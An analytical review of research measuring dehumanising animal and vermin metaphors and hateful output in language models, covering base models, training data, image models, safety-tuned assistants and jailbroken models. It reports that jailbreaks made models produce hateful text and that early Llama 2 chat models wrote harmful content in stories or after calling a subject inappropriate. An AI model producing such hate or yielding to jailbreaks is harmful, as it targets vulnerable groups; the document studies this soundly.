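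These percentages are probably too high. For Romanian BERT, the breakdown shows 14.7% for animal words about men and 7.8% about women, but the model's score for all categories together is 4.6%. One category cannot exceed the total, so the breakdown must have a different denominator. For every model reported on its own, the figures are whole multiples of 1/1,400 after rounding, but 14 subjects of one gender and 15 predicates, with 20 completions for each combination, make 4,200 completions. If the counts cover all 4,200 and the researchers divided by 1,400, every figure is three times too high and the average for animal words is about 2%. The other possibility is that the breakdown covers only five of the fifteen predicates.

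Even a corrected figure would not measure how often the models use metaphors for ethnic or religious groups. The subjects are men, women, boys and girls, and half of them are singular, so many of the sentences are not about a group. Literal uses also count. If the lexicon lists dogs, for example, a sentence about a girl who likes dogs is included. Some animal names have also become ordinary insults. One Italian completion in the paper calls a woman a *troia*, which literally means "sow" but is commonly used as a sexual insult.

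The scores for the BERT and GPT-2 families are not directly comparable, because BERT supplied one word per blank while GPT-2 could supply several, and a single listed word was enough to flag a completion. Nozza and colleagues attribute GPT-2's higher scores to this difference.

A score based on the 20 most probable completions doesn't reflect what a reader would usually see, because it counts them all equally, even though the first might have a probability of 30% and the twentieth 0.1%. For the smaller English BERT model, 3.6% of the top 20 completions contained a listed word, compared with 1.2% of the highest-ranked completions. Sampling from the model's probabilities would give a different number.

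Touileb and Nozza (2022), in *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models*, repeated the test on nine Danish, Norwegian and Swedish BERT-type models. They reported 1.64% for animal words and suggested that cultural differences explain the gap with other languages. But their category figures do not match their overall scores either. For the Norwegian model NB-BERT, the categories add up to about 14%, while the overall score is 0.69%. The ratio is almost exactly 20, the number of completions per sentence, and most of the other models show a similar one. Touileb and Nozza therefore seem to have divided the category counts by the number of sentences instead of completions, in which case animal words made up about 0.08% of completions.

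On these corrected figures, the Scandinavian rate is about one twenty-fifth of the earlier rate. Culture may contribute to the difference, but there are simpler explanations. Two of the nine models mostly returned punctuation. The lexicons were translated automatically from an Italian list, and Touileb and Nozza found wrong and missing words in the Norwegian one. The counts also vary widely between models. NorBERT produced animal words equally often for both genders, but half of the 18 combinations of model and gender produced none.

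Two extensions of HONEST have used subjects closer to the usual targets of dehumanising language. One of them, *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), tested five English models and found a word from HONEST's lexicon of hurtful words in 7.1% of the most probable completions. For BERTweet, a model trained on tweets, the figure was 11.4%, against 3.5% with the original male and female subjects. In one BERT model, the hurtful words for LGBTQIA+ subjects were mainly about prostitution and homosexuality, so vermin terms do not seem to explain the increase. The lexicon lists "homosexual" as a hurtful word, which inflates the count for these subjects.

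*Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) extends the test to marginalised groups in particular regions, using nine generative models and sentences in Arabic, German and English. Some models had high scores for identities based on ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation in the Arabic-speaking world. But the HurtLex word list lacked hurtful words that the models produced in Arabic and German, so low scores in those languages may only reflect these gaps. The scores cover offensive words in general, so the rate of metaphors for ethnic groups is unknown.

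### Newer base models

In *FAIRBELIEF*, Setzu, Marchiori Manerba and colleagues (2024) reran HONEST on larger English models, using both the original and the LGBTQIA+ subjects. They collected up to 100 completions per sentence and averaged the scores. The three sizes of GPT-2 scored between 17.6% and 20.5%, the first Llama models between 10.3% and 11.0%, Llama 2 between 12.2% and 13.1%, and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, between 10.4% and 16.3%. The older BERT models scored below 5%, although they again had the advantage of supplying single words.

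Size made little difference within the Llama families. The 30-billion-parameter Llama scored slightly higher than the 7-billion one, and the 70-billion Llama 2 scored slightly lower than the 7-billion one. Larger models predict text better, but that does not by itself make offensive continuations less likely if the training data contain many of them.

Setzu and colleagues published only overall scores, so their results cannot show whether animal words became rarer between GPT-2 and Llama. There is no known count by category for any newer base model, including Llama, OLMo and Qwen. Mendu and colleagues tested six somewhat more recent models, but reported figures only for hate and violence as a whole. The only animal-word counts for base models therefore describe systems several years old, and both sets of counts have doubtful denominators.

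### Hateful text and ape comparisons in training data

A base model learns its continuations from its training data, so it makes sense to measure how much dehumanising text the data contain. Much of the data comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that developers filter to make training sets. Estimates of how much of the archive is hateful differ by a factor of more than twenty.

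*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) compared three ways of finding hate speech in the archive: two classifiers, both trained at least partly on social media, and a list of hateful words and phrases. Its estimates, as cited in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), were between 4.02% and 5.24%, or 17.78% if a single match with the list was enough. Some of the flagged pages were pornography that mentioned violence towards particular ethnic groups, so even a correct flag does not necessarily indicate political or racial propaganda.

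Mendu and colleagues got much lower figures by separating pages that promote hate or violence from pages that discuss them. They labelled a million pages from Common Crawl and a million from each of two filtered collections, C4 and FineWeb.

| Collection | Promotes hate or violence | Discusses hate or violence |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% |

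In all three collections, pages that discuss hate far outnumber pages that promote it, by about six to one in Common Crawl and twelve to one in FineWeb. If vermin metaphors follow the same pattern, they appear in a base model's training data more often in histories, news reports and condemnations than in text by people who mean them. This would help explain why harmless openings so rarely lead to hateful text. It would also make the choice of opening matter more, since a few words can indicate which kind of page the model is continuing. The filtering for C4 and FineWeb removed pages with listed hateful and sexual words, but it did not lower the share of pages that promote hate. One reason is that it also removed much harmless material, such as shopping pages, which makes everything that remains a larger share of the total.

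None of these figures measures how often the metaphor appears. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (2024) comes closer, with 565,304 paragraphs from film subtitles and Common Crawl forums. One classifier flagged 8.03% of them as dehumanising, and a simpler keyword method flagged 10.6%. Both methods look for moral disgust and extreme hostility as well as animal metaphors. The researchers chose which forums to include, so the percentages are a poor guide to the web as a whole.

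Comparisons of Black people with apes have received more attention in collections of captioned images. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, examined LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, which contain about 400 million and 2.3 billion captioned images from Common Crawl. They print a selection of images that a hate-speech classifier had flagged and whose captions contain "gorilla", and describe such images as dehumanising depictions of Black people. They do not say how many of the captions make that comparison, so the selection shows that such material is present but not how common it is.

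The same researchers tested whether a larger collection contains a larger share of hateful text. The classifier flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions sampled from the smaller collection and 0.344% of 12.8 million sampled from the larger one. The sampling error is much too small to explain the difference. At these rates, the smaller collection would have about 1.2 million flagged captions and the larger about 8 million.

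The larger size may not have caused the increase, though. The curators kept only images that matched their captions well enough, and they lowered the required score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection, so weaker filtering could explain it. The classifier also flagged some captions that are not clearly hateful. It gave a hate probability of 0.90 to a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. The study compares only two collections, so it does not show that the share of hateful text generally rises with size.

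### Ape labels in image models

Several tests have looked for the ape comparison in models that connect images with text. These models learn associations between words and people from web data similar to that used to train language models, though they do not write sentences. In an early public case in 2015, Google's photo app labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black man, and his friend as "gorillas". According to Birhane and colleagues, the problem was still unsolved in 2023.

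CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image matches each of several written labels. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) tested it on 10,000 photographs of faces, adding "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" to the demographic labels, along with three labels related to crime. CLIP assigned 4.9% of the faces to one of the four non-human labels. It had to choose from the researchers' list, so this figure doesn't measure how often it would make the comparison unprompted.

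Birhane and colleagues ran a similar test with 597 standardised portraits, replacing the demographic labels with "human being". They compared two models with the same design, one trained on each LAION collection. The share of faces labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% with the smaller collection to 9.4% with the larger. Most of that drop went to "criminal" and "suspicious person" rather than to the ape labels. The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14.0% to 77.4%, and of Black women from 21.2% to 41.3%.

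This is a serious racial bias, but it is evidence of criminal stereotypes, not of explicit dehumanising metaphors. It resembles the pattern Goff and colleagues found in people, in which a racial association persists without any open comparison. Birhane and colleagues also warn that a synonym for "human being", different labels or a different model size could easily reverse the result. Every model they tested chose "a photo of a human being" for fewer than one face in five, perhaps partly because few people would caption a portrait that way.

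### Mirroring and amplification

There is good evidence that base models learn the same associations as their training data, but it is doubtful that they reproduce them at the same strength. People often describe a base model as a mirror of its training data, which could mean either.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied the first claim with OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models whose training data are public. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one term, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they recorded which sentence the model found more probable. They then measured how strongly the two words go together in the training data, using pointwise mutual information:

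PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

P(a, b) is how often the words a and b occur together, and P(a) · P(b) is how often they would by chance. Subtracting the value for "Italy" and "diligent" from the value for "Italy" and "lazy" shows how far the data favour the stereotype.

The model also tended to show a stronger stereotyped preference on pairs with a larger difference in the data, after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training and consistently present from step 2,000 onwards. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotyped preferences grew mostly in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills. If vermin metaphors follow the same pattern, a model would learn them early, as part of learning the language. However, Yahia and colleagues tested stereotypes, which are much more common in ordinary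 text than vermin metaphors, and this kind of correlation does not show whether the model exaggerates what it has learned.

The same study also shows that training data alone do not determine the outcome. Ten Pythia models trained on the same data differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Their overall scores on one test differed by at most four percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. A metaphor rate from a single model could depend on chance to a similar extent, particularly if it comes from a few prompts about one group.

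The researchers also compared 25 mixtures of training data. On one test, models trained on just one of two collections chose the stereotyped sentence 61.0% and 61.9% of the time, but a model trained on a mixture of the two chose it 63.5% of the time. If models simply reflected their training data, the mixture's score should have fallen between the other two, though the random seed could explain part of this small difference. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit reduced gender bias on both tests but raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other, so a source's reputation is a poor predictor of the effect of removing it.

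Touileb and Nozza likewise found that Scandinavian-language models trained only on Wikipedia and news did not produce fewer offensive words than models whose data included less selective web text. NorBERT, trained on Norwegian newspapers and Wikipedia, scored 2.6%, while its successor NorBERT2, which was also trained on web pages, scored 1.6%. The models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that cleaner data are useless.

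The clearest evidence of amplification concerns gender and occupations. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared OLMo 7B with Dolma, the collection it was trained on. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in sentences that named the occupation. They then gave the base model neutral, positive and negative openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and counted the gendered words in its continuations. Their measure is the average distance from an even split:

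skew = average over occupations of |share of male words − 0.5|

The skew was 0.25 in the data and 0.35 in the model's output. For a single occupation, this would be a change from a 75–25 split to an 85–15 split. The model exaggerated the imbalance in most sectors, but in personal care the skew fell from 0.08 to 0.02.

Part of the increase may come from the method. Thaler and colleagues counted the training data sentence by sentence, but they discarded any continuation that contained both male and female words. This removes the most balanced texts and could make the output look more skewed. Their openings also differ from the contexts in which Dolma mentions occupations, so the model may have been continuing a narrower kind of text than the one they counted.

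Sampling settings can cause amplification as well, but in opposite directions for common and rare patterns. At a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p′ = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

Suppose a model must choose between two words and gives "he" a probability of 75%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises this to about 83%. If the choice is instead between a vermin metaphor at 1% and an ordinary continuation at 99%, the same setting lowers the metaphor's probability to about 0.14%. Thaler and colleagues found that sampling settings had little practical effect on their results, so temperature does not explain the amplification they measured. But that amplification was of a majority pattern, so it does not show that base models also exaggerate rare metaphors.

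Researchers could test this directly by comparing how often a model calls a group vermin after a given kind of opening with how often writers in its training data do so after the same kind of opening. Dolma and the OLMo models are public, so this test could be run now, but no published result is known.

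## What safety-tuned assistants still write

The most direct way to measure what safety training changes is to give the same prompts to a base model and to the assistant its developer made from it. If R_base is the share of base-model outputs with some feature and R_tuned is the assistant's share, the relative reduction is:

reduction = 1 − R_tuned / R_base

Nobody appears to have published the rate of these metaphors for both a base model and the safety-tuned assistant built from it. The available comparisons measure toxicity, which covers rude or hateful text of almost any kind, or hostility, which researchers estimate from the tone of a sentence. They also reflect everything a developer does after training the base model, including training it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so they don't isolate the effect of refusal training.

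### Toxicity before and after tuning

The largest recorded drop in toxic output is in *Llama 2* (2023), which compared four base models with the chat models Meta had made from them, using prompts about social groups from the ToxiGen dataset. Between 21.2% and 26.1% of the base models' outputs were toxic, counting implicitly hateful text, compared with 0.00% to 0.02% of the chat models' outputs.

Meta sampled from the base models at a temperature of 0.1, and presumably did the same with the chat models. At such a low setting, the test could easily miss rare outputs.

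Meta also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training. It held the helpfulness training data fixed at about 900,000 examples and varied the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. As the number rose, the worst answers to risky prompts gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed the same. The safety scores came from Meta's own rating model, and they cover every kind of unsafe answer, from scams to bad medical advice.

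Other developers' models improved much less on ToxiGen. The 7-billion-parameter Falcon went from 14.5% to 7.9% after instruction tuning, and MPT of the same size went from 22.3% to 16.3%. Meta's heavy investment in safety examples probably explains part of the difference. Training a model to follow instructions may do little by itself to stop it from writing abuse.

Even for Llama 2, the size of the effect depends on the test. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports toxicity rates of 9.2% for the 7-billion-parameter base model and 6.3% for its chat version, which scored 0.00% in Meta's test. The prompts came from six smaller datasets. Toxicity fell on three and rose on three, in one case from 7% to 15%. Most of these rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per dataset, so a rise of that size could be chance.

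Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested two newer pairs, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model toxic and harmless openings to complete and scored the continuations with Perspective, a Google tool that rates comments for toxicity. Their main measure, "toxicity probability", can't be the average score they describe, because the base Llama's figure on toxic openings is 98.75% and its highest reported score is 0.84. In similar tests, the term usually means the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic output in several attempts, which would fit the numbers better. If it means that here, the figures are higher than the share of individual outputs that were toxic.

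| Model | Prompts | Base | Tuned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ToxiGen | 21.25% | 0.00% | over 99.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | ToxiGen | 24.60% | 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| Falcon 7B | ToxiGen | 14.53% | 7.89% | 46% |
| MPT 7B | ToxiGen | 22.32% | 16.33% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | Six smaller datasets | 9.2% | 6.3% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless openings | 20.33% | 2.58% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Toxic openings | 98.75% | 62.79% | 36% |
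| Mistral 7B | Harmless openings | 21.67% | 4.67% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | Toxic openings | 99.50% | 79.26% | 20% |

All the figures in the table measure toxicity. In the two newest pairs, tuning removed most of the toxicity after harmless openings and much less of it after toxic ones. An assistant given half of an abusive text still tends to finish it in the same style, as a base model would. But most of what it adds is probably not about social groups. Zhang and colleagues found that Perspective's separate score for attacks on a person's identity was low compared with its scores for insults and profanity.

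*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reported a very different result from Meta's. It used ToxiGen prompts as a "stress" test for four tuned models and found toxic text in 34% to 40% of the responses. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest share, at 39.5%. Meta's safety training is unlikely to have become so much worse in a year. The two tests may have used different classifiers, thresholds and prompts. The format may also matter, because a model learns to behave like an assistant mainly in text laid out as a conversation. If it is given a list of hateful sentences as plain text, it may simply extend the list.

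### Hostility towards "them"

Another set of comparisons measures how models write about outsiders in general. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, collected two thousand sentences from each of 56 models, half beginning "We are" and half beginning "They are". A classifier labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Their measure of hostility compares the odds of a negative sentence for the two openings:

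OR = [p_they / (1 − p_they)] / [p_we / (1 − p_we)]

Here p_they is the share of "They are" sentences that are negative, and p_we is the same share for "We are" sentences. The researchers adjusted for sentence length and vocabulary variety. A value of 1 means no difference. Base models scored about 2, so if 10% of a model's "We are" sentences were negative, about 18% of its "They are" sentences would be. In human-written web text the value was 1.69.

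Tuned models generally scored lower. The researchers also compared models of the same size from three pairs of families: OPT and OPT-IML, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, and Pythia and Dolly 2.0. Tuning significantly reduced hostility towards "them" but not the tendency to write warmly about "us". This tuning mainly taught the models to follow instructions and didn't include the kind of refusal training that commercial assistants receive, so the comparison probably understates the effect of safety training.

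Some of the gap between base and tuned models in the wider comparison could come from the prompts. The base models received only the two opening words. Most of the tuned models couldn't produce varied sentences from so little, so the researchers gave them an instruction preceded by a random sentence from the web. Among the few models that could handle both versions, hostility fell sharply with the longer prompt in Google's Gemma-7B-IT but rose in Google's text-bison.

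This test also does not count vermin metaphors specifically. It would label both "They are lice" and "They are very ill" as negative. One of the published examples of a "negative" sentence is a company's apology for an inconvenience. The word "they" need not refer to a social group. The same limits apply to the later version of the study, in which Hu and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 77 models.

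*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in Mandarin with ten models and added prompts naming 240 social groups. It compared base and tuned models as two sets, without matching every assistant to its own base model. The tuned models had a smaller sentiment gap between sentences about "we" and "they", but the toxicity gap often remained. In nearly all the models, sentences about "them" scored higher for toxicity on Perspective, usually by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

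An average difference as small as 0.02 could mean that every sentence about outsiders was very slightly ruder, or that one sentence in forty scored 0.8 higher and the rest were the same. Only the second would plausibly indicate explicit metaphors, and the averages can't distinguish the two cases.

Both teams also studied real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. In English, "They are" sentences had 40% higher odds of being negative than "We are" sentences in ChatGPT's replies, compared with 120% higher odds in users' messages. In Chinese, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found more hostility in the replies than in the messages. They treat this result as exploratory, and they had too few explicitly feminine references to say much about gender.

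### Developers' own safety tests

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards report a "harmless response rate", the share of harmless replies to single test messages that ask for something the company prohibits. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, the rate was 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for the older Opus 4. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 97.84%, about 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of its card.

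These rates combine hateful content with drugs, self-harm, child abuse and other subjects, so a high total could hide a weak result on one of them. For example, a model that scored 98.76% overall on ten equally weighted subjects could have scored 100% on nine and 87.6% on the tenth. The Mythos Preview tests also added a subject for controlled substances and rearranged several others, so small differences in scores between cards may reflect changes in the tests as well as the models.

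The 98.76% figure does not imply a metaphor rate of at most 1.24%, because testers chose requests that break the rules, and a harmless reply can still mention the metaphor.

The most visible new safeguards target high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model with two levels of protection, in which Fable has additional safeguards for these areas. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that Fable 5.1's successor also sends many biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models. Neither measure should make much difference to what the models write about social groups.

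### Where the metaphors still appear

An assistant can write that a group of people are rats for several reasons, only some of which are failures of safety training. The table lists six situations where this could happen. The evidence for most of them is thin, and there is no known count of the metaphors in any of them.

| Situation | Use or mention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting history | Mention | No known measurement |
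| Translation | Mention, but looks like use | No known measurement |
| Classifying posts | Mention | No known measurement |
| Fiction and role-play | Use by a character | Testers' remarks on early Llama 2 chat models |
| Continuing a user's text | Usually use | Toxicity scores |
| Plain failure | Use | Toxicity scores after harmless openings |

An assistant that explains the Rwandan genocide has to give the word *inyenzi* and its meaning. This is a mention as long as the answer makes clear whose word it is. Long summaries can lose that attribution. An assistant might write "The newspaper described the islanders as rats" and, two sentences later, "By spring the rats had taken over the harbour". Most readers would understand that the second sentence still gives the newspaper's view, but an LLM judge shown only that sentence would reasonably label it as use.

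Translations are especially hard to distinguish from assertions, because a translator normally adds no attribution. If a user asks for an English version of a propaganda broadcast, a faithful answer contains only the propagandist's sentences, and softening them would mislead a court or a historian. An evaluator has to see the user's request to know that the assistant isn't asserting them, so studies that label outputs without their prompts will count accurate translations as the assistant's own use of the metaphors.

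Moderators also ask assistants to decide whether a post is hateful, as Saffari and colleagues did with their four judges. A one-word label contains no metaphor, but an explanation of it will often repeat the offending phrase. Meta chose not to filter its training data more aggressively partly because, as *Llama 2* notes, models trained on less filtered data may be easier to adapt for detecting hate speech.

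Refusals can contain mentions in the same way. In *Guardrails, not Guidance*, Tint (2025) quotes a Llama 2 model's reply to a question about whether transgender people would be "different people" if society reversed gender roles. The model declined to endorse discrimination and repeated the phrase "different people" to reject it. The phrase isn't a vermin metaphor, but an assistant that refuses to call a group vermin may well repeat that word too.

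Fiction is harder to classify because a character can use a metaphor that the story as a whole condemns. Meta had more than 350 people try to make Llama 2's chat models misbehave. Some reported that early versions would write things in a song or story that they otherwise refused to write. Testers also found that somewhat later versions would call a subject inappropriate and then write about it anyway, a problem that Meta reported fixing in the final versions. These reports, from 2023, concern harmful content in general and give no frequencies.

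Leto, Vásquez and colleagues (2025) studied role-play and erotica in *Dehumanization of LGBTQ+ Groups in Sexual Interactions with ChatGPT*. They took about 38,000 messages from sexual conversations in WildChat and applied the vermin vector that Mendelsohn and colleagues had developed for newspapers. They removed all of ChatGPT's replies because they were interested in how people write about LGBTQ+ groups, so the results describe users' writing and not the assistant's.

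On average, those users' words for LGBTQ+ people were less similar in context to vermin words than neutral words such as "person" were. Outdated terms such as "homosexual" were closer to vermin words than other LGBTQ+ terms were. Text about lesbian and transgender people also had more negative sentiment scores than text about other groups. The findings bear on assistants only indirectly, through the kind of text that users ask them to continue. The requests in this sample do not seem to have been full of vermin comparisons.

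When an assistant continues a user's text, it writes in the user's voice and may not distance itself from what it writes. A metaphor in such a continuation can reasonably be counted as use, unless the passage quotes or condemns it. The evidence is best for this situation. Zhang and colleagues read a selection of highly toxic outputs and judged that every one depended on its prompt. In one continuation they print, the model finishes an insult and then declines to engage with that kind of language.

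An assistant would plainly fail if it called a group vermin in its own voice when answering an ordinary question. The nearest figures are the overall toxicity rates of 2.6% and 4.7% that Zhang and colleagues found for the two tuned models after harmless openings. Both are small open models, and their task was to continue a text. The rate for metaphors about groups in ordinary conversation is probably far lower.

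A rate that low would be hard to measure. If one reply in 100,000 contained the metaphor, a test with 10,000 replies would have a 90% chance of finding none. WildChat has about a million conversations, so at that rate it would contain around ten cases even if each conversation had only one reply. Hu and colleagues have already extracted ChatGPT's sentences beginning "They are" from this collection. Searching the replies for vermin words and reading the matches would be a modest extension of their work, although the results would describe versions of ChatGPT that are now several years old.

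### Stereotypes without the metaphor

Assistants that avoid animal, vermin and disease metaphors can still treat groups unequally, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that such metaphors persist. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 23 recent models for short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The models made up the rest. The 79 facts and 36 situations produced 2,844 stories per model in each language, or about 650,000 in total.

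Other language models then extracted each character's profile, and the researchers looked for facts that occurred together unusually often. Their measure is called lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

P(b | a) is the share of characters with trait b among those given trait a, and P(b) is the share among all characters. If 2% of all characters were Jewish but 5% of those with a high income were, the lift would be 5% / 2% = 2.5. The researchers kept the statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

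All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with financial professions, and ten linked high income with being Jewish. More capable models showed a weak tendency to produce more harmful associations. Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt reduced the number somewhat, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters didn't.

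None of these stories has to contain a hateful sentence. A reader who saw one story about a Jewish banker would have no reason to object, because the pattern appears only when thousands of stories are compared. A hate-speech classifier would therefore miss it. For the same reason, the results are compatible with Le Jeune and colleagues' remark that well-trained modern models rarely produce openly harmful text. They give this as part of their reason for doing the study, but they did not measure how often such text occurs.

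The count depends on some debatable choices. All the raters lived in Britain, although the stories were in ten languages and many associations appeared in only one or two. A lift of 2 can mean a rise from 1% to 2%, which few readers would notice. The researchers compared models by size, provider and ability, so their results don't show whether safety training made these associations more or less common than in the base models.

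*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compared prompts that openly named Black Americans with prompts that contained only a speaker's words in African American English. Training on human feedback made the models' statements about the named group more favourable, but it did not remove their negative judgements about speakers of the dialect. The models tested are now old, and the study measured stereotypes about character and employment and did not count animal comparisons.

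Tint similarly concludes that safeguards stop open homophobia but leave a subtler bias in how models respond to LGBTQ+ slang. The evidence for this is weaker, because the study's table shows the reverse of what the text concludes. In all seven models, more slang went with more positive responses and fewer negative ones.

These studies test for stereotypes, which are a different harm from the metaphors, so they can't show whether safety training has removed the metaphors. A developer who trains an assistant not to call Jews parasites has succeeded if the assistant stops doing so, even if its stories contain too many Jewish bankers. Stopping an assistant from producing vermin propaganda on request is worthwhile even if the training only hides prejudice.

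Stereotypes and animal metaphors are not entirely separate harms, though. Nazi propagandists called Jews swindlers as well as parasites, so an assistant that avoids the animal words but still associates Jews with money has lost only part of that vocabulary. This is a good reason to measure stereotypes alongside metaphors, but a count of stereotypes doesn't show how often an assistant uses the metaphors.

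A shift from open metaphors to indirect ones would be stronger evidence that suppression had failed. An assistant might no longer call the islanders rats but still write that they swarm, breed or infest a neighbourhood. If tuning reduced the open comparisons but not these verbs, much of the original meaning would survive. Mendelsohn and Budak have already searched tweets for such words, and researchers could apply their method to text from paired base and tuned models. No published study appears to have done so.

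## What jailbroken models write

Studies of jailbroken models mostly report a hate rate. Nobody appears to have published a metaphor rate for them, although one large audit examined the vermin and disease words in their output. Asserting that an ethnic or religious group are vermin is hate speech under the definitions in these studies, so a model's true hate rate is an upper limit on its metaphor rate for the same prompts.

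### Hateful output with and without jailbreaks

For *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 11,016 outputs from six models. They wrote six short requests, three for something negative about a group and three for something neutral or positive, and used them for 34 groups defined by race, religion, citizenship, gender, sexuality or disability. Each model received every request three times in plain form and three times with each of two jailbreaks. Two researchers labelled each output by hand, and a third joined if they disagreed. The team counted an output as hateful if it attacked or disparaged people because of their identity.

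| Requests | Outputs | Hateful | Not hateful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3,672 | 340 (9%) | 2,051 (56%) | 1,281 (35%) |
| Jailbroken | 7,344 | 3,301 (45%) | 2,146 (29%) | 1,897 (26%) |

The 45% doesn't mean that jailbroken models agreed to write hateful text 45% of the time. Half of the requests asked for something neutral or positive, so the overall rate R is an average of two others:

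R = ½ · r_negative + ½ · r_friendly

With R at 45%, the rates of hateful text for negative requests and for friendly (neutral or positive) ones must add up to about 90%. They could be 90% and 0%, for example, or 70% and 20%. Shen and colleagues don't publish the split, but friendly requests must have produced some of the hateful text. Each model received 918 negative requests, and GPT-3.5 produced 1,079 hateful outputs, so at least 161 of them were replies to friendly requests. This would be very surprising without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks probably changed the tone of the model's answers as well as preventing refusals.

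Excluding refusals, the hateful share rises from 14% of answers to plain requests to 61% of answers to jailbroken ones. This rise may largely reflect which requests the models answered rather than a change in tone. Without a jailbreak, the models presumably refused negative requests far more often than friendly ones. If all 1,281 refusals were of negative requests, the models answered only 555 negative requests, and the 340 hateful outputs could be up to 61% of those answers.

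The 45% figure also includes OPT, a base model Meta released in 2022, which had no refusal training to bypass. Dolly2 is similar in this respect, since Databricks tuned it on 15,000 examples of ordinary tasks such as brainstorming and answering questions. OPT produced the fewest hateful outputs of the six models, 310 out of 1,836, perhaps because base models often don't follow instructions.

### Insults and animal comparisons

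Most of this hateful text probably contains no explicit dehumanising metaphor. Shen and colleagues print one hateful example from each model, and only the one from Baichuan2, a Chinese model, compares its target to an animal, by calling an Arab a pig. This is a borderline case, because it insults one person, not Arabs as a group. The example from Vicuna, an open model built on Meta's first Llama, calls the reader a toad but attacks immigrants as a drain on society. GPT-3.5's example describes Native Americans as uncivilised and says they deserve eradication, which is animalistic dehumanisation in Haslam's sense, although it names no animal.

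To find the words that most influenced three automatic hate-speech detectors, the researchers also blanked out one word at a time in 1,000 of the texts and recorded how much each detector's score changed. The 15 most influential words for each detector include names of groups, such as "gay" and "whites", and terms such as "inferior", "burden" and "criminals". None is an animal, vermin or disease term. The test left out words that appeared fewer than 20 times, so vermin terms may have been too rare to include, or they may have been common but had little effect on the detectors. Reading the 3,641 hateful texts would show which explanation is right. Other researchers have already reused this collection for other purposes.

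Men and Christians had the highest hate rates, though neither group is a usual target of vermin propaganda. Excluding refusals, 61.5% of outputs about men and 61.2% of those about Christians were hateful, compared with 33.6% of those about bisexual people. The gap between men and bisexual people remains large when refusals are included (45% versus 24%). The rates for men and Christians may be high only because developers trained these models more carefully to protect minorities.

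### The 2026 replication

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same six models and added GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They collected 16,524 outputs, too many to label by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini as an LLM judge. GPT-5-mini labelled 734 of the 5,508 outputs without jailbreaks as hateful (13%), and 4,320 of the 11,016 outputs with jailbreaks (39%). The table compares the two studies, with 1,836 outputs per model in each.

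| Model | Hateful, 2025 | Hateful, 2026 | Refused, 2025 | Refused, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 335 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 321 | 0 | 789 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 693 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 339 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 319 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 703 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 | – | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | – | 0 | – | 1,520 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | – | 1,253 | – | 6 |

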